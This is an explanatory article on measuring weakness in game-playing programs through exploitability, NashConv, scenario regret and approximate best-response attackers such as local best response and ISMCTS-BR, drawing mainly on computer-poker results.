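# Approximate exploitability and regret estimates as measures of weakness in multi-agent policies

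## What do exploitability and regret measure?

Exploitability and regret measure how weak a game-playing program is at its worst. Exploitability is how much an opponent could win from the program on average if that opponent knew exactly how the program plays and tried only to exploit it. Regret is the gap between the program's result from one particular starting situation and the best result any player could have achieved there. Both compare the program with an ideal that nobody can compute in a large game, so researchers estimate them. They build the strongest attacker they can and measure how much it wins, or they have another program play the same situation and record how much better it does. Much of this practice comes from computer poker, and it has since spread to Go, simulated football and other games because a good match record is poor evidence that a program is safe against opponents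 it has not faced.

### Policies, best responses and the gain from deviating

Most of the theory is about two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Examples are chess, Go and two-player ("heads-up") poker. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation a player can observe. In poker, neither player can see the other's cards. A player with two queens has the same view of the table whether the opponent holds aces or a weak hand, so the policy must give the same action probabilities in both cases. Game theorists call a group of states that the player cannot tell apart an information set; a plainer term is "decision point". In chess and Go, where both players can see everything, a decision point is just a position.

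A best response to a fixed policy, called the target policy, is a strategy that earns the most against it. A best responder knows the target policy's probabilities, such as how often it bluffs, but cannot see the hidden cards. When each player's policy is a best response to the other's, neither player can gain by switching alone, and the pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game, no opponent can hold an equilibrium policy below a fixed average result, called the value of the game. If the players take turns in each seat, the values cancel, and an equilibrium player at worst breaks even on average.

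Distance from equilibrium is treated as weakness because of that guarantee, which is specific to two-player zero-sum games. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) notes that the term "exploitability" traditionally applies only to these games. With more players, or with payoffs that do not sum to zero, even finding an equilibrium is PPAD-hard, which means roughly that nobody expects an efficient general method.

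To make the measure exact, let $u_i(\pi)$ be player $i$'s average winnings when everybody follows the joint policy $\pi$, and let $\pi_{-i}$ stand for the policies of everybody except $i$. Player $i$'s gain from deviating to a best response is

$$\delta_i(\pi) = \max_{\pi_i'} u_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - u_i(\pi).$$

NashConv adds these gains up, and exploitability divides the sum by the number of players $n$:

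$$\text{NashConv}(\pi) = \sum_i \delta_i(\pi), \qquad \text{Exploitability}(\pi) = \frac{\text{NashConv}(\pi)}{n}.$$

Both are zero at a Nash equilibrium and positive everywhere else. In a zero-sum game the $u_i(\pi)$ terms cancel in the sum, so only the winnings of the two best responders remain. This is convenient because the seats in a game can be unequal. In *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) computed a nearly perfect strategy for limit hold'em, the poker variant with fixed bet sizes, and found that the dealer's seat is worth between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb/h (thousandths of a big blind per hand, where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). So a player who loses 88 mbb/h from the other seat may be making no mistakes, but you can't tell without knowing the game's value. Averaging over both seats removes the need to know it.

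The definitions above are those used in *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes the standard software library for this kind of research, and in *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2022). Other papers define exploitability differently, and their values can differ by a factor of two. *Computing Approximate Equilibria in Sequential Adversarial Games by Exploitability Descent* (Lockhart, Lanctot and colleagues, 2019) uses the term for one player's gain alone. *Easy as ABCs* (2024) uses it for the undivided sum of the players' gains, and the 2026 paper on multiplayer games uses it for the largest individual gain.

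A poker program that folds every hand loses the small blind (half a big blind) in one seat and the big blind in the other. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, list its exploitability as 750 mbb/h, while Timbers, Bard and colleagues list its NashConv as 1500. For a program that always calls, the two papers give 1163 and 2330. The figures differ because exploitability averages the losses over the two seats and NashConv adds them, but a reader comparing them directly would think the later programs were twice as bad. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021), a report on reproducing published results, warns that original papers may use either measure, and uses exploitability throughout.

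### A worked example, and why an attacker gives a lower bound

Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to work through by hand. In this example, a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and the target policy plays rock with probability 0.5, paper with probability 0.3 and scissors with probability 0.2.

| Attacker always plays | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
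| Paper | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Rock | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Scissors | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.2 |

The best response is to play paper every time. Mixing cannot do better, because a mixture earns a weighted average of the three rows' payoffs, which cannot exceed the largest of them. If both players use the target policy, each earns 0 and could gain 0.3 by deviating, so NashConv is 0.6 and exploitability is 0.3.

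An attacker who never tries paper can do no better than play rock and lose 0.1 per round. Those results make the target policy look sound, even slightly profitable, although its weakness is unchanged. An attacker who plays paper 80% of the time and rock otherwise earns 0.22 per round, which reveals most of the weakness.

A third attacker, the equilibrium policy, shows that a strong player is not necessarily a good attacker. It plays each move a third of the time, which makes it unbeatable in the long run, but it also wins nothing on average from this target or any other. The first version of *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with an opponent who always plays rock. It also gives an example from Leduc poker, a less trivial toy game with six cards, in which a near-equilibrium policy played against a badly exploitable learned policy and won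 only about 30% of what a best response would have won.

The general argument is short. A best response earns the maximum over all possible policies, and an attacker is one of those policies, so

$$u_i(\text{attacker}, \pi_{-i}) \le \max_{\pi_i'} u_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}).$$

The average expected winnings of such attackers, with one in each seat, cannot exceed the true exploitability, and equal it only if the attackers are best responses. A large average therefore proves that the target policy is weak, but a small one may mean either that the target is good or that the attackers are bad. Where the exact maximum is available, it can be used as an upper bound for comparison. *AlphaExploitem* (2026), a study of poker programs that try to profit from weak opponents, reports winnings as a fraction of the best-response value. It leaves out one near-equilibrium opponent whose best-response value is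 about 0.001 big blinds per hand, because at that size the fraction is mostly noise.

The bound also applies only to expected winnings, which an experimenter estimates by averaging over a limited number of hands. Bowling and colleagues put the standard deviation of a single hand of limit hold'em at around 5 big blinds, and the 95% confidence interval after 100,000 hands at 31 mbb/h. A lucky attacker can therefore score above the true exploitability, particularly when the target's exploitability is low. The attacker must also face the same hidden information as any other player. An attacker that sees the opponent's cards can win more than any legitimate best response, so its winnings are no longer a lower bound on exploitability. For this reason, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues do not let their attacker search on the real hidden state.

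### Why exact values are usually out of reach

The exact calculation holds the target policy fixed and covers the whole tree of possible games. It multiplies the payoff at each ending by the probability that chance and the target policy would lead there, then works backwards. Wherever the attacker has a decision, it adds up each action's value across all the states that look alike to the attacker and chooses the action with the highest total. The value at the root is what a best response earns. *NashDreamer* (2026) uses this method on small and medium-sized games, querying a trained network at every decision point and then computing best responses over the full tree. The only approximation left is the network's numerical output.

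The walk is slow in large games because it visits every state. Johanson and colleagues counted 9.17 × 10<sup>17</sup> states in limit hold'em, which would take ten years to visit at three billion states per second. (*Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games* (Johanson, 2013) gives a lower count, 3.16 × 10<sup>17</sup>, which would still take more than three years.) In 2011 the group cut the time to about a day by reorganising the computation.

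The biggest saving came from walking the tree of public events, meaning the bets and the shared cards. The attacker cannot see the target's hand, so the calculation needs the probability that the target reaches a given public situation with each of its possible hands. These probabilities do not depend on the attacker's hand, because the target cannot see it. One list can therefore be used for up to 1,326 attacker hands, and the group estimated that this alone gave a speed-up of about 110 times. At the end of a hand, they sorted the possible holdings by strength and kept running totals instead of comparing every pair of holdings, which was 7.7 times faster. Treating suits as interchangeable wherever they are strategically equivalent shrank the tree by another factor of 21.5. The remaining work was split into 24,570 independent pieces of about four and a half minutes each, which would take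 76 days on one processor or a little over a day on 72.

Among seven programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition, exact exploitability ranged from 135 to 422 mbb/h. For comparison, a professional hopes to win about 50 mbb/h, and a player who folds every hand loses 750. The competition's top-ranked program, Rockhopper, was exploitable for 300 mbb/h, yet it had beaten the least exploitable of the seven by 3 mbb/h. Bowling and colleagues later found a sharper disagreement between match results and exploitability when they played older programs against Cepheus, their own near-perfect program, whose exploitability is 0.986 mbb/h. The University of Alberta's 2009 entry lost less to Cepheus than its 2008 entry had (18.9 mbb/h against 22.5), even though the 2009 entry was more exploitable (441 mbb/h against 267). Johanson and colleagues cautioned about reading exploitability as a forecast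 of losses, since an opponent who does not already know the complete strategy is unlikely to win the full amount.

One shortcut is to do the exact calculation in a simplified game that merges similar hands. Johanson and colleagues also tested this. As training went on, exploitability kept falling in the simplified game, but in the real game it fell quickly and then slowly rose again. An attacker in the simplified game cannot tell the merged hands apart, so it can miss weaknesses, much like the rock-paper-scissors player who never tries paper.

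No-limit hold'em lets players bet any whole number of dollars they have, which makes the game much larger. Johanson counted 1.4 × 10<sup>48</sup> decision points in the version used in the 2009 competition and 6.4 × 10<sup>161</sup> in the version introduced in 2010. Merging equivalent suits reduces the second count to a few times 10<sup>160</sup>, and most papers quote 10<sup>160</sup>. The two versions are almost the same game. In both, a player starts with 200 big blinds, but for the 2010 version the competitors multiplied all the dollar amounts by fifty, which allowed many more distinct bet sizes. Johanson doubted that a program gains much from distinguishing a $99 bet from a $101 bet out of a $20,000 stack. Much of the game's size therefore adds little strategically, but a full walk still has to cover it. Timbers, Bard and colleagues give roughly 10<sup>170</sup> decision points for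 Go.

The practical limit is far below these numbers. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) released code that computes exact exploitability in roughly 30 to 90 seconds for five games, including a version of liar's dice and variants of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. The largest has 29 billion states and 27 million decision points. Beyond that scale, researchers use substitutes. *NashPG* (2025) combines approximate exploitability with head-to-head matches in its large games. For no-limit hold'em, *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* (2026) still uses local best response, a method that attacks a poker policy by looking one action ahead.

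Rudolph and colleagues are wary of two common alternatives, exact results in tiny games and head-to-head results. A tiny game like Leduc rewards numerical precision at a few recurring decision points, whereas a large game tests play in situations the program never encountered in training. Head-to-head results can be cyclic, as in rock-paper-scissors, so beating one opponent is weak evidence that a program will beat another. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) raises a related worry that fixed sets of opponents can favour brittle programs that have specialised in those opponents' quirks.

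### Where exploitability stops being informative

Exploitability would tell us little about some programs even if we could calculate it exactly and without using any compute. A deterministic chess program, for example, always makes the same move in the same position, so a best responder knows every reply in advance. If any line of play beats the program, the best responder plays that line and wins every game. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues conclude that a strong chess program that loses to one particularly clever line has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns, since both are maximally exploitable. The measure can separate unbeatable programs from beatable ones, but it hardly distinguishes among the beatable ones, which probably include every chess and Go program of interest.

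Exploitability can be meaningful even for a deterministic strategy. PULPO, one of the seven poker programs from 2010, also played deterministically, and its exploitability was 399 mbb/h. Because the deal is random and the opponent cannot see PULPO's hand, even a best responder wins some hands and loses others, so the average can take many different values. Chess has no deal to average over, and it would be more useful there to know how hard the winning line is to find. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues suggest measuring that directly, by how much training an attacker needs before it starts to win.

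### Regret in a single scenario

Exploitability compresses a whole game into one number. To find out where a policy goes wrong, researchers ask the question again from many different starting points. A scenario is one setting of the environment's free parameters, such as the starting positions of the pieces or players (many papers call it a level). Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, who looked for weaknesses in a football-playing policy, define the target policy's regret in scenario $\theta$ as

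$$R(\theta) = V(\text{optimal}, \text{target} \mid \theta) - V(\text{target}, \text{target} \mid \theta).$$

Here $V(A, B \mid \theta)$ is the average return of policy $A$ when it plays against policy $B$ from that start. The opponent is the target policy in both terms, and only one side changes hands. If "optimal" means whatever earns the most against this opponent, regret is the same thing as the gain from deviating $\delta_i$, for one side, in a game that begins at $\theta$. (Learning theorists use the word differently. For them regret is what an algorithm has lost over many rounds by not having played the best single strategy in hindsight. Bowling and colleagues use it in that sense.)

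Regret is more useful than low return for finding a policy's mistakes, because a return can be low even when no better result was possible. Consider two chess positions, with a win worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. In the first, the target policy has a bare king against a king and queen, and the opponent knows the routine win. The return is −1, but the best achievable return is also −1, so the regret is zero. In the second, the target policy has a winning pawn ending but lets it slip to a draw, so the return is 0 and the regret is 1. A search for low returns would select the first position, which reveals no mistakes by the policy, and there are countless positions like it. A search for high regret would select the second. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) applies the same reasoning to a program that designs environments for another to learn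 in. The designer's reward is the payoff difference between two agents in the same environment, which favours environments that are difficult but solvable.

Researchers almost never have the optimal policy, so they substitute another policy they do have, called a reference policy. A reference policy cannot earn more on average than the best achievable return, so the estimate is again a lower bound on regret. If no reference policy can win the pawn ending, the estimate misses the blunder.

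### Searching for many weaknesses at once

Quality-diversity search keeps the best example it finds of each of many kinds of scenario, whereas a search that kept only the scenario with the highest regret would return one weakness, perhaps with many near-copies. In MAP-Elites, the simple version that Samvelyan and colleagues build on, the researcher first chooses a few descriptive features, such as the ball's position on the pitch, and divides their range into a grid. This grid is the archive, and each cell can hold one scenario. The search starts by storing some random scenarios in the archive with their scores. It then repeatedly picks a stored scenario at random, changes it slightly, scores the new version, and uses its features to determine which cell it belongs to. The new scenario is stored if that cell is empty or if it scores higher than the scenario already there. After many rounds,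 the archive holds a high-scoring scenario for each kind of situation the search has reached. Because scores decide which scenarios are kept, errors in the scores affect both the archive and the new scenarios made from it. If a scenario's estimate is too high by luck, it stays in its cell in place of better candidates, and the scenarios made from it inherit its features. If the reference policy cannot exploit a serious mistake, the scenario containing that mistake scores low and is replaced by one with a milder mistake that the reference policy can exploit.

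## What does a one-step look-ahead reveal about poker programs?

No-limit hold'em is too large for anyone to compute an exact best response, but a fairly crude attacker wins very large amounts from programs that look evenly matched when they play each other. Lisý and Bowling (2016) introduced this attacker, local best response (LBR), in *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*. It looks one action ahead and assumes that nobody will bet after that. Poker researchers still use it to get a lower bound on exploitability, although a low score is easy to misread as evidence that a program is hard to exploit.

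### How LBR chooses an action

Hold'em has four rounds of betting. Each player starts with two private cards, and the dealer turns up three shared cards before the second round, a fourth before the third round and a fifth before the last. On each turn a player can fold and give up the pot, check or call (put in only what is needed to stay in the hand), or bet more.

LBR knows how often the target policy takes each action with each hand, but it can't see which hand the target holds. There are 1,326 possible two-card hands. LBR rules out the ones containing a card it can see and gives the rest equal probability. Each time the target acts, LBR updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule. If $r(h)$ is the current probability of hand $h$, and $\sigma(a \mid h)$ is the probability that the target takes action $a$ with that hand in this situation, the update is

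$$r(h) \leftarrow \frac{r(h)\,\sigma(a \mid h)}{\sum_{h'} r(h')\,\sigma(a \mid h')}.$$

If the target always raises with two aces but raises with a seven and a two only one time in ten, a raise multiplies the odds of aces against seven-two by ten. LBR uses the target's real probabilities and does not merge similar hands, so the updated distribution is exact.

LBR then finds its chance of winning, $w$, by dealing out every possible combination of the remaining shared cards. If the pot is $P$ and LBR must pay $c$ to stay in, calling is worth

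$$U(\text{call}) = wP - (1-w)c.$$

Folding counts as zero, because the money already in the pot is gone either way. For a bet that adds $b$ on top of the call, LBR first adds up the probability $f$ that the target will fold. It then takes the folding hands out of the distribution and recalculates its chance of winning against what is left. This new chance, $w'$, is usually lower than $w$, since most players fold their weak hands. The bet is worth

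$$U(\text{bet } b) = fP + (1-f)\big[w'(P+b) - (1-w')(c+b)\big].$$

LBR repeats the calculation for every bet size the experimenter has chosen. It takes the action with the highest value, or folds if none has a positive value.

As an example, take a pot of 10 with nothing to call, and a possible bet of 10. LBR has a 0.55 chance of winning if it checks. The target would fold to the bet with probability 0.4, and if it calls, LBR's chance of winning falls to 0.45. Checking is worth 0.55 × 10 = 5.5. Betting is worth

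$$0.4 \times 10 + 0.6 \times (0.45 \times 20 - 0.55 \times 10) = 6.1,$$

so LBR bets, even though it expects to be behind whenever the target calls. The profit comes from the folds. These numbers imply that LBR would have beaten the folding hands 70% of the time, so against them checking was worth 7 and betting is worth the whole 10. Against the hands that call, betting is worth 3.5 and checking 4.5. Weighted by how often each case occurs, LBR gains 1.2 and gives back 0.6.

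The assumption behind these values is usually false, because real programs do bet again. The lower bound still holds, because researchers report the average amount LBR wins when the hands are played out. LBR uses the formula only to choose its actions, so a bad assumption just makes it worse at exploiting the program.

### What LBR found in 2016

Lisý and Bowling tried LBR on four programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition: Slumbot and Act1, which came second and third in 2016, and two older University of Alberta entries called Hyperborean. The developers of all four simplified the game by merging similar hands and allowing only a few bet sizes, solved the simplified game approximately, and had the program match each real situation to its nearest equivalent in that game.

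For each test, LBR played 50,000 deals twice, once from each seat, so that both players got the same cards. To further reduce the effect of luck, Lisý and Bowling averaged the result over all the hands the target could have held, rather than using only the one it held. Together the two techniques narrowed the confidence intervals by roughly 20%.

They also varied the set of actions LBR could choose from. The smallest set allowed only folding and calling. A second added a pot-sized bet and an all-in bet (everything the player has left). The largest had 56 bets, the all-in bet and 55 sizes from a twentieth of the pot to about 95 times the pot. In some tests LBR used its formula in all four rounds, and in others it only checked and called until the third round. The table gives LBR's winnings in mbb/h with 95% confidence intervals.

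| LBR's menu | Rounds | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold, call | 1–4 | 1,048 ± 68 | 721 ± 56 | 522 ± 50 | 407 ± 47 |
| Fold, call | 3–4 | 1,006 ± 76 | 608 ± 61 | 496 ± 55 | – |
| Fold, call, pot, all-in | 3–4 | 4,040 ± 147 | 3,852 ± 141 | 4,020 ± 115 | 2,597 ± 140 |
| 56 bets | 1–4 | 619 ± 117 | 574 ± 125 | 763 ± 84 | 2,429 ± 134 |
| 56 bets | 3–4 | 5,062 ± 152 | 4,675 ± 152 | 3,763 ± 104 | 3,302 ± 122 |

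Every one of the four lost more than 3,180 mbb/h to its most successful attacker, with 97.5% confidence. A player who folds every hand loses 750. So against a worst-case opponent, any of these programs would have done better to give up at the start of each hand. Nothing in the competition results hinted at this. Less than 24 mbb/h decided each of the matches among the top three programs of 2016. (The winner, Baby Tartanian8, is missing from the table because its developers could not support the evaluation in time. Lisý and Bowling expected it to be highly exploitable too.)

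Slumbot had beaten Act1 in the competition, yet LBR's best result was 4,020 against Slumbot and only 3,302 against Act1. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017), a paper about a later poker program, describes the match between the two as a statistical tie, within 20 mbb/h, and puts Act1's advantage in exploitability at 1,300. That advantage depends heavily on which bets LBR can use. It is 1,423 with pot-sized and all-in bets, and 461 with 56 bets in the last two rounds. With 56 bets from the first round it reverses, and Slumbot looks much less exploitable. Even the best results don't settle which program is more exploitable, because both are lower bounds and Act1 may have a bigger weakness that LBR never found.

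Lisý and Bowling also tried to find out which simplification caused the losses. They limited LBR to bet sizes from Hyperborean's simplified game, so that no unfamiliar bets needed translating. LBR still won 4,743 mbb/h from the 2013 version and 4,789 from the 2014 version, about as much as it won with 56 bets. Most of the losses LBR found therefore came from merging hands, at least if the programs had solved their simplified games well, as Lisý and Bowling believed. Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, puts more weight on the problem of translating real situations into simplified ones, with bet sizes as the main example. A program whose simplified game includes only bets of 10,000 and 15,000 chips cannot properly account for the price of calling a bet of 12,000. This is a real problem, but it cannot explain these Hyperborean results, because LBR made no unfamiliar bets.

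### Why more options can lower the bound

The estimates for Slumbot run from 496 to 4,020 mbb/h, an eightfold range. This is partly because an attacker that can't bet wins little from its good hands. But LBR sometimes does worse when it has more betting options. Against both versions of Hyperborean, it won less with 56 bets in all four rounds than by only folding and calling. Extra options could never hurt a true best responder, because it could ignore them. *Approximate Exploitability* lists this problem among LBR's main defects.

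This happens because LBR is greedy. It picks whichever action looks best on the assumption that betting ends there, so it tends to make large early bets, and the target folds while the pot is still small. If LBR waited, the pot would grow, the target's later actions would reveal more about its hand, and the target would lose more from its mistakes. When LBR used none of its 56 betting options until the third round, its winnings from Slumbot rose from 763 to 3,763.

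Lisý and Bowling checked this explanation on a target simple enough to solve by hand, a player who calls everything. The best response is to wait until all the shared cards are out and then go all-in with any hand that is more likely than not to win. That happens on half the hands, and the attacker wins three quarters of those bets. With the competition's stacks of 200 big blinds, it earns

$$200 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times \left(\tfrac{3}{4} - \tfrac{1}{4}\right) = 50$$

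big blinds per hand. LBR won 34 when it could go all-in from the first round and 49 when it had to wait for the third. What makes this case instructive is that LBR's assumption about its opponent is exactly right, since the target never bets and never folds. The mistake is in what LBR assumes about itself. It values each action as though it will have no chance to bet later, when it will know more, so it goes all-in as soon as it is a slight favourite.

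In limit hold'em the bets are fixed, so an attacker cannot commit its whole stack early, and acting greedily should hurt it less. *Approximate Exploitability* reports that LBR found 99.1% of the exact value against a player who always calls, but only 64.6% against one who acts at random, even though random play is very weak. The researchers concluded that a fixed rule of thumb can bias the bound, so they trained an attacker instead.

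A practical way to use LBR is to try several menus and keep the highest result, as Moravčík and colleagues did. Every setting gives a valid lower bound on exploitability, so the highest is the most informative. A single LBR figure means little without the menu and rounds used to produce it.

### What a negative bound means

Lisý and Bowling also tested a program that did not merge hands. In exchange, it was limited to four actions: fold, call, a pot-sized bet and all-in. Moravčík and colleagues report that even with stacks of 100 big blinds, half the usual size, the strategy occupied almost two terabytes and took about 14 processor-years to solve.

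When LBR used the same four actions, it lost 536 mbb/h. Lisý and Bowling could compute a full best response limited to those actions, and it wins 90 mbb/h, so LBR had failed to find a weakness that existed.

LBR's result is a lower bound of −536 on the program's exploitability, which is uninformative because exploitability is never negative. The size of the loss measures how badly LBR played against this program, but does not show that the program is strong.

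With 56 bets, LBR won 2,403 mbb/h from the same program. The program had to treat each unfamiliar bet as one of the few it had a strategy for, and it often responded badly. With only seven actions, LBR won 1,849. Lisý and Bowling also tried a softer translation method, in which the program chooses at random between neighbouring bet sizes, and LBR still won 1,981 ± 224.

Moravčík and colleagues ran LBR against this program and against their own, DeepStack. DeepStack works out a new strategy at every decision from the actual cards and bets instead of storing a complete one, and a neural network estimates what happens beyond its search. It therefore never has to translate a bet. In an experiment with 33 professional players, DeepStack had won 486 ± 40 mbb/h after a correction for luck. LBR won the following amounts, again in mbb/h:

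| LBR's menu | Program with unmerged hands | DeepStack |
|---|---|---|
| Fold and call in all rounds | −424 ± 37 | −428 ± 87 |
| Fold, call, pot, all-in in rounds 3–4 | −536 ± 87 | −383 ± 219 |
| 56 bets in rounds 3–4 | 2,403 ± 87 | −775 ± 255 |
| 56 bets in round 2 | 1,008 ± 68 | −602 ± 214 |

When LBR can only fold or call, the two programs are indistinguishable. When it can also make pot-sized and all-in bets, DeepStack looks slightly worse, if anything. The programs separate only when LBR can choose from more bet sizes, where it wins more than two big blinds per hand from the other program but cannot beat DeepStack. These last results are good evidence that DeepStack does not share the other program's trouble with unfamiliar bets, but they do not set an upper bound on its exploitability. Moravčík and colleagues listed its lower bound as zero and acknowledged that finding its weaknesses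 might require a more sophisticated look-ahead.

### LBR after DeepStack

The 2016 results concern programs built on simplified games, which Schmid considers mostly obsolete. The programs that replaced them, such as DeepStack, search during play. LBR loses to the best known of these, but researchers have continued to compare programs by how much it loses.

*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020) introduced ReBeL, a program that won 881 ± 94 mbb/h from LBR. The paper compares this with DeepStack's 383 ± 112, which is the result in the table above with one standard deviation in place of a 95% interval. These figures don't show that ReBeL is less exploitable than DeepStack, because both imply a bound below zero, and the program with unmerged hands also won more from LBR than DeepStack did on the same menu. The results against Slumbot are more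 telling. ReBeL won 45 ± 5 mbb/h from it, whereas LBR had won 4,020 from the 2016 version. ReBeL is surely the better poker player, but LBR could win more because it was designed to exploit the opponent in front of it, while ReBeL was trained to approximate an equilibrium.

In *Unlocking the Potential of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks*, Zarick, Pellegrino and colleagues (2020) rebuilt DeepStack from its published description. Their version won 536 ± 68 mbb/h from an LBR that could only fold and call (it is a coincidence that this matches the earlier 536). It then lost to Slumbot by 63 ± 40 over 150,000 hands. The ranges are one standard error, so the loss to Slumbot is only suggestive. Still, anyone who had judged the program by LBR alone would have expected a comfortable win. Limiting LBR to folding and calling also made it a poor test, since that version had already failed to expose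 a program exploitable for 2,403.

LBR remains in use partly because it takes little computation. In principle, an experimenter has to query the target for its response with each of 1,326 hands after each bet being tested, but programs that search during play usually solve for all their possible hands at once. Testing $n$ bet sizes therefore takes only about $n + 1$ times as long as normal play. In 2016, a batch of 1,000 hands took up to half an hour when LBR could only fold or call, and up to eight hours with 56 bets. At eight hours per batch, 100,000 hands would take 800 hours of computation, which a cluster can divide among many processes.

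A decade later, *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games*, co-written by Lisý, used LBR to track a poker program's progress during training. The program chooses its bets from a continuous range and trained for four days on one graphics processor. LBR only checked and called in the first two rounds, after which it could fold, call, bet the pot or go all-in. Each LBR test took about 12 CPU-hours, compared with 120 for a set of matches against Slumbot. The finished program was level with Slumbot over 900,000 hands, at 13.5 ± 36.7 mbb/h.

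Its final LBR value was −1,622.7 ± 158.9, but the researchers do not state whose winnings these are. They plot the value with the Slumbot matches as head-to-head performance, which suggests that the winnings are the program's. In that case, LBR won about 1.6 big blinds per hand, and the program has a serious weakness that its even score against Slumbot does not show. If they are LBR's, LBR lost and the bound is uninformative. Researchers should therefore always state who won when they report an LBR figure.

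*PokaiTrainer* (2026) adapts the method from poker to the official competition format of Pokémon battles. At each decision, the attacker is told the program's strategy and picks the reply with the highest value according to the program's own payoff estimates. By those estimates, the attacker gains 0.117 per decision, on a scale from −1 to 1, when the program always plays its most probable action, and 0.0004 when the program randomises as its solver recommends. Neither number is a lower bound on exploitability, because the payoff estimates may be wrong. The attacker's win rate in actual games gives a lower bound, with 50% meaning that the attacker found nothing to exploit. However, with 256 games per test, the margin of error is about six percentage points, so the test could easily miss a small weakness.

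## How is a best response learned, and how close does it come to the exact value?

Local best response (LBR) uses a hand-written rule to value poker actions, and it does badly when the rule is wrong. *Approximate Exploitability* replaced the rule with a trained attacker, which learns by playing against the target and can plan several actions ahead. This attacker usually wins more than 90% of what an exact best response would win against simple targets, but it won less than a third of what LBR had won against a strong poker program.

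### Why it helps to freeze one player

An attacker learns against a target policy that the experimenter has frozen, so the target acts with the same probabilities in the millionth game as in the first. The attacker can therefore treat the target's decisions as chance events, like the deal of a card. If the target folds to a certain bet 40% of the time, the attacker's problem is the same as if a weighted coin made that decision. This problem is stable, whereas when two programs learn by playing each other, each one's best strategy changes whenever the other improves.

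This leaves an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, in which a single learner tries actions in a fixed environment and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. Let $s$ be everything the attacker can observe, such as its own cards and the bets so far, and let $h$ be a full state of the game that fits those observations, including the target's cards. The value of taking action $a$ is

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{h} \Pr(h \mid s)\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a') \,\Big|\, h, a\Big].$$

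Here $s'$ is the attacker's next decision point, and the expectation is over the target's replies and any cards dealt in between. If the game ends first, the payoff replaces the maximum. The probabilities $\Pr(h \mid s)$ depend only on chance and the target's policy, because the attacker's own earlier choices multiply the probability of every $h$ by the same factor, which cancels.

A policy that always takes the action with the highest $Q$ is an exact best response. If a trained attacker wins less than this policy, the shortfall comes from its learning or search rather than from how the experimenter set up the problem.

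### How ISMCTS-BR works

The 2022 version of *Approximate Exploitability* calls its attacker ISMCTS-BR, short for "information set Monte Carlo tree search best response". It follows the design of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go by combining a neural network with a tree search. Before each action, the attacker simulates many continuations of the game (800 in the 2020 experiments on games with hidden information). Each simulation has four steps:

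1. The attacker draws a hidden state, such as the target's two cards, from the exact distribution given everything the target has done so far. LBR uses Bayes' rule in the same way.
2. It plays the game forward. On the target's turns, it samples from the target's real action probabilities. On its own turns, it favours actions that did well in earlier simulations, that the neural network recommends, or that it has hardly tried.
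3. When it reaches a state that no earlier simulation has visited, it stops and uses the network's estimate of the final result. If the game ends first, it uses the actual payoff.
4. It adds the result to a running average at each decision point along the way.

After the last simulation, the attacker chooses its action according to how often the search took each one. The search keeps running averages for each decision point rather than for each hidden state. One simulation may give the target two aces and the next a seven and a two, but both results go into the same average, so the attacker cannot base its choice on cards it should not see.

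The network learns from the attacker's games against the target. At each decision point it outputs a predicted result $v$ and a probability $p(a)$ for each action. Training compares these with the actual result $z$ and with the share of simulations $q(a)$ that the search gave to each action, by minimising

$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a q(a)\log p(a) + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where the last term discourages large network weights $\theta$. A better network makes the search more accurate, and the search then gives the network better examples to copy.

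Drawing from the exact distribution is the main change from ordinary information set search, which draws from the wrong one and may never converge to a best response. For example, if a target raises only with strong hands, an attacker that gives it weak hands in half the simulations after a raise will call too often.

This kind of inference is safe for an attacker because the target cannot change, but it can make a program that has to defend itself easier to exploit. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* tested search programs that guessed an opponent's hidden state from its actions. In Leduc poker, the guessing raised the programs' exploitability from 0.907 to 1.207, which the researchers attribute to a worst-case opponent's ability to act deceptively.

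ISMCTS-BR needs the target's action probabilities both to infer the hidden state and to simulate the target's replies. If the target is slow to query, an experimenter can train a second network to imitate it. If the target returns only moves, the experimenter can query it repeatedly and estimate the probabilities from how often each move appears. A poor imitation weakens the attack but does not invalidate the bound, as long as the final score comes from games against the real target. The attacker also has to list every possible hidden state with its probability, which is easy with 1,326 poker hands but impossible in games with too many states to fit in memory.

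Many researchers use general-purpose learners instead. A deep Q-network (DQN) learns to estimate $Q(s,a)$ directly from play and then takes the highest-valued action. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) shifts the action probabilities in small steps towards actions that have earned more. Both can attack a target that only returns moves, and neither needs a list of its hidden states. But the network must learn from experience what a raise reveals about the target's cards, whereas ISMCTS-BR calculates this. That calculation should make learning faster and more accurate, but *Approximate Exploitability* compares ISMCTS-BR with LBR, not with a plain DQN or PPO attacker, so it is unclear how much ISMCTS-BR improves on them.

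### Accuracy where the exact value is known

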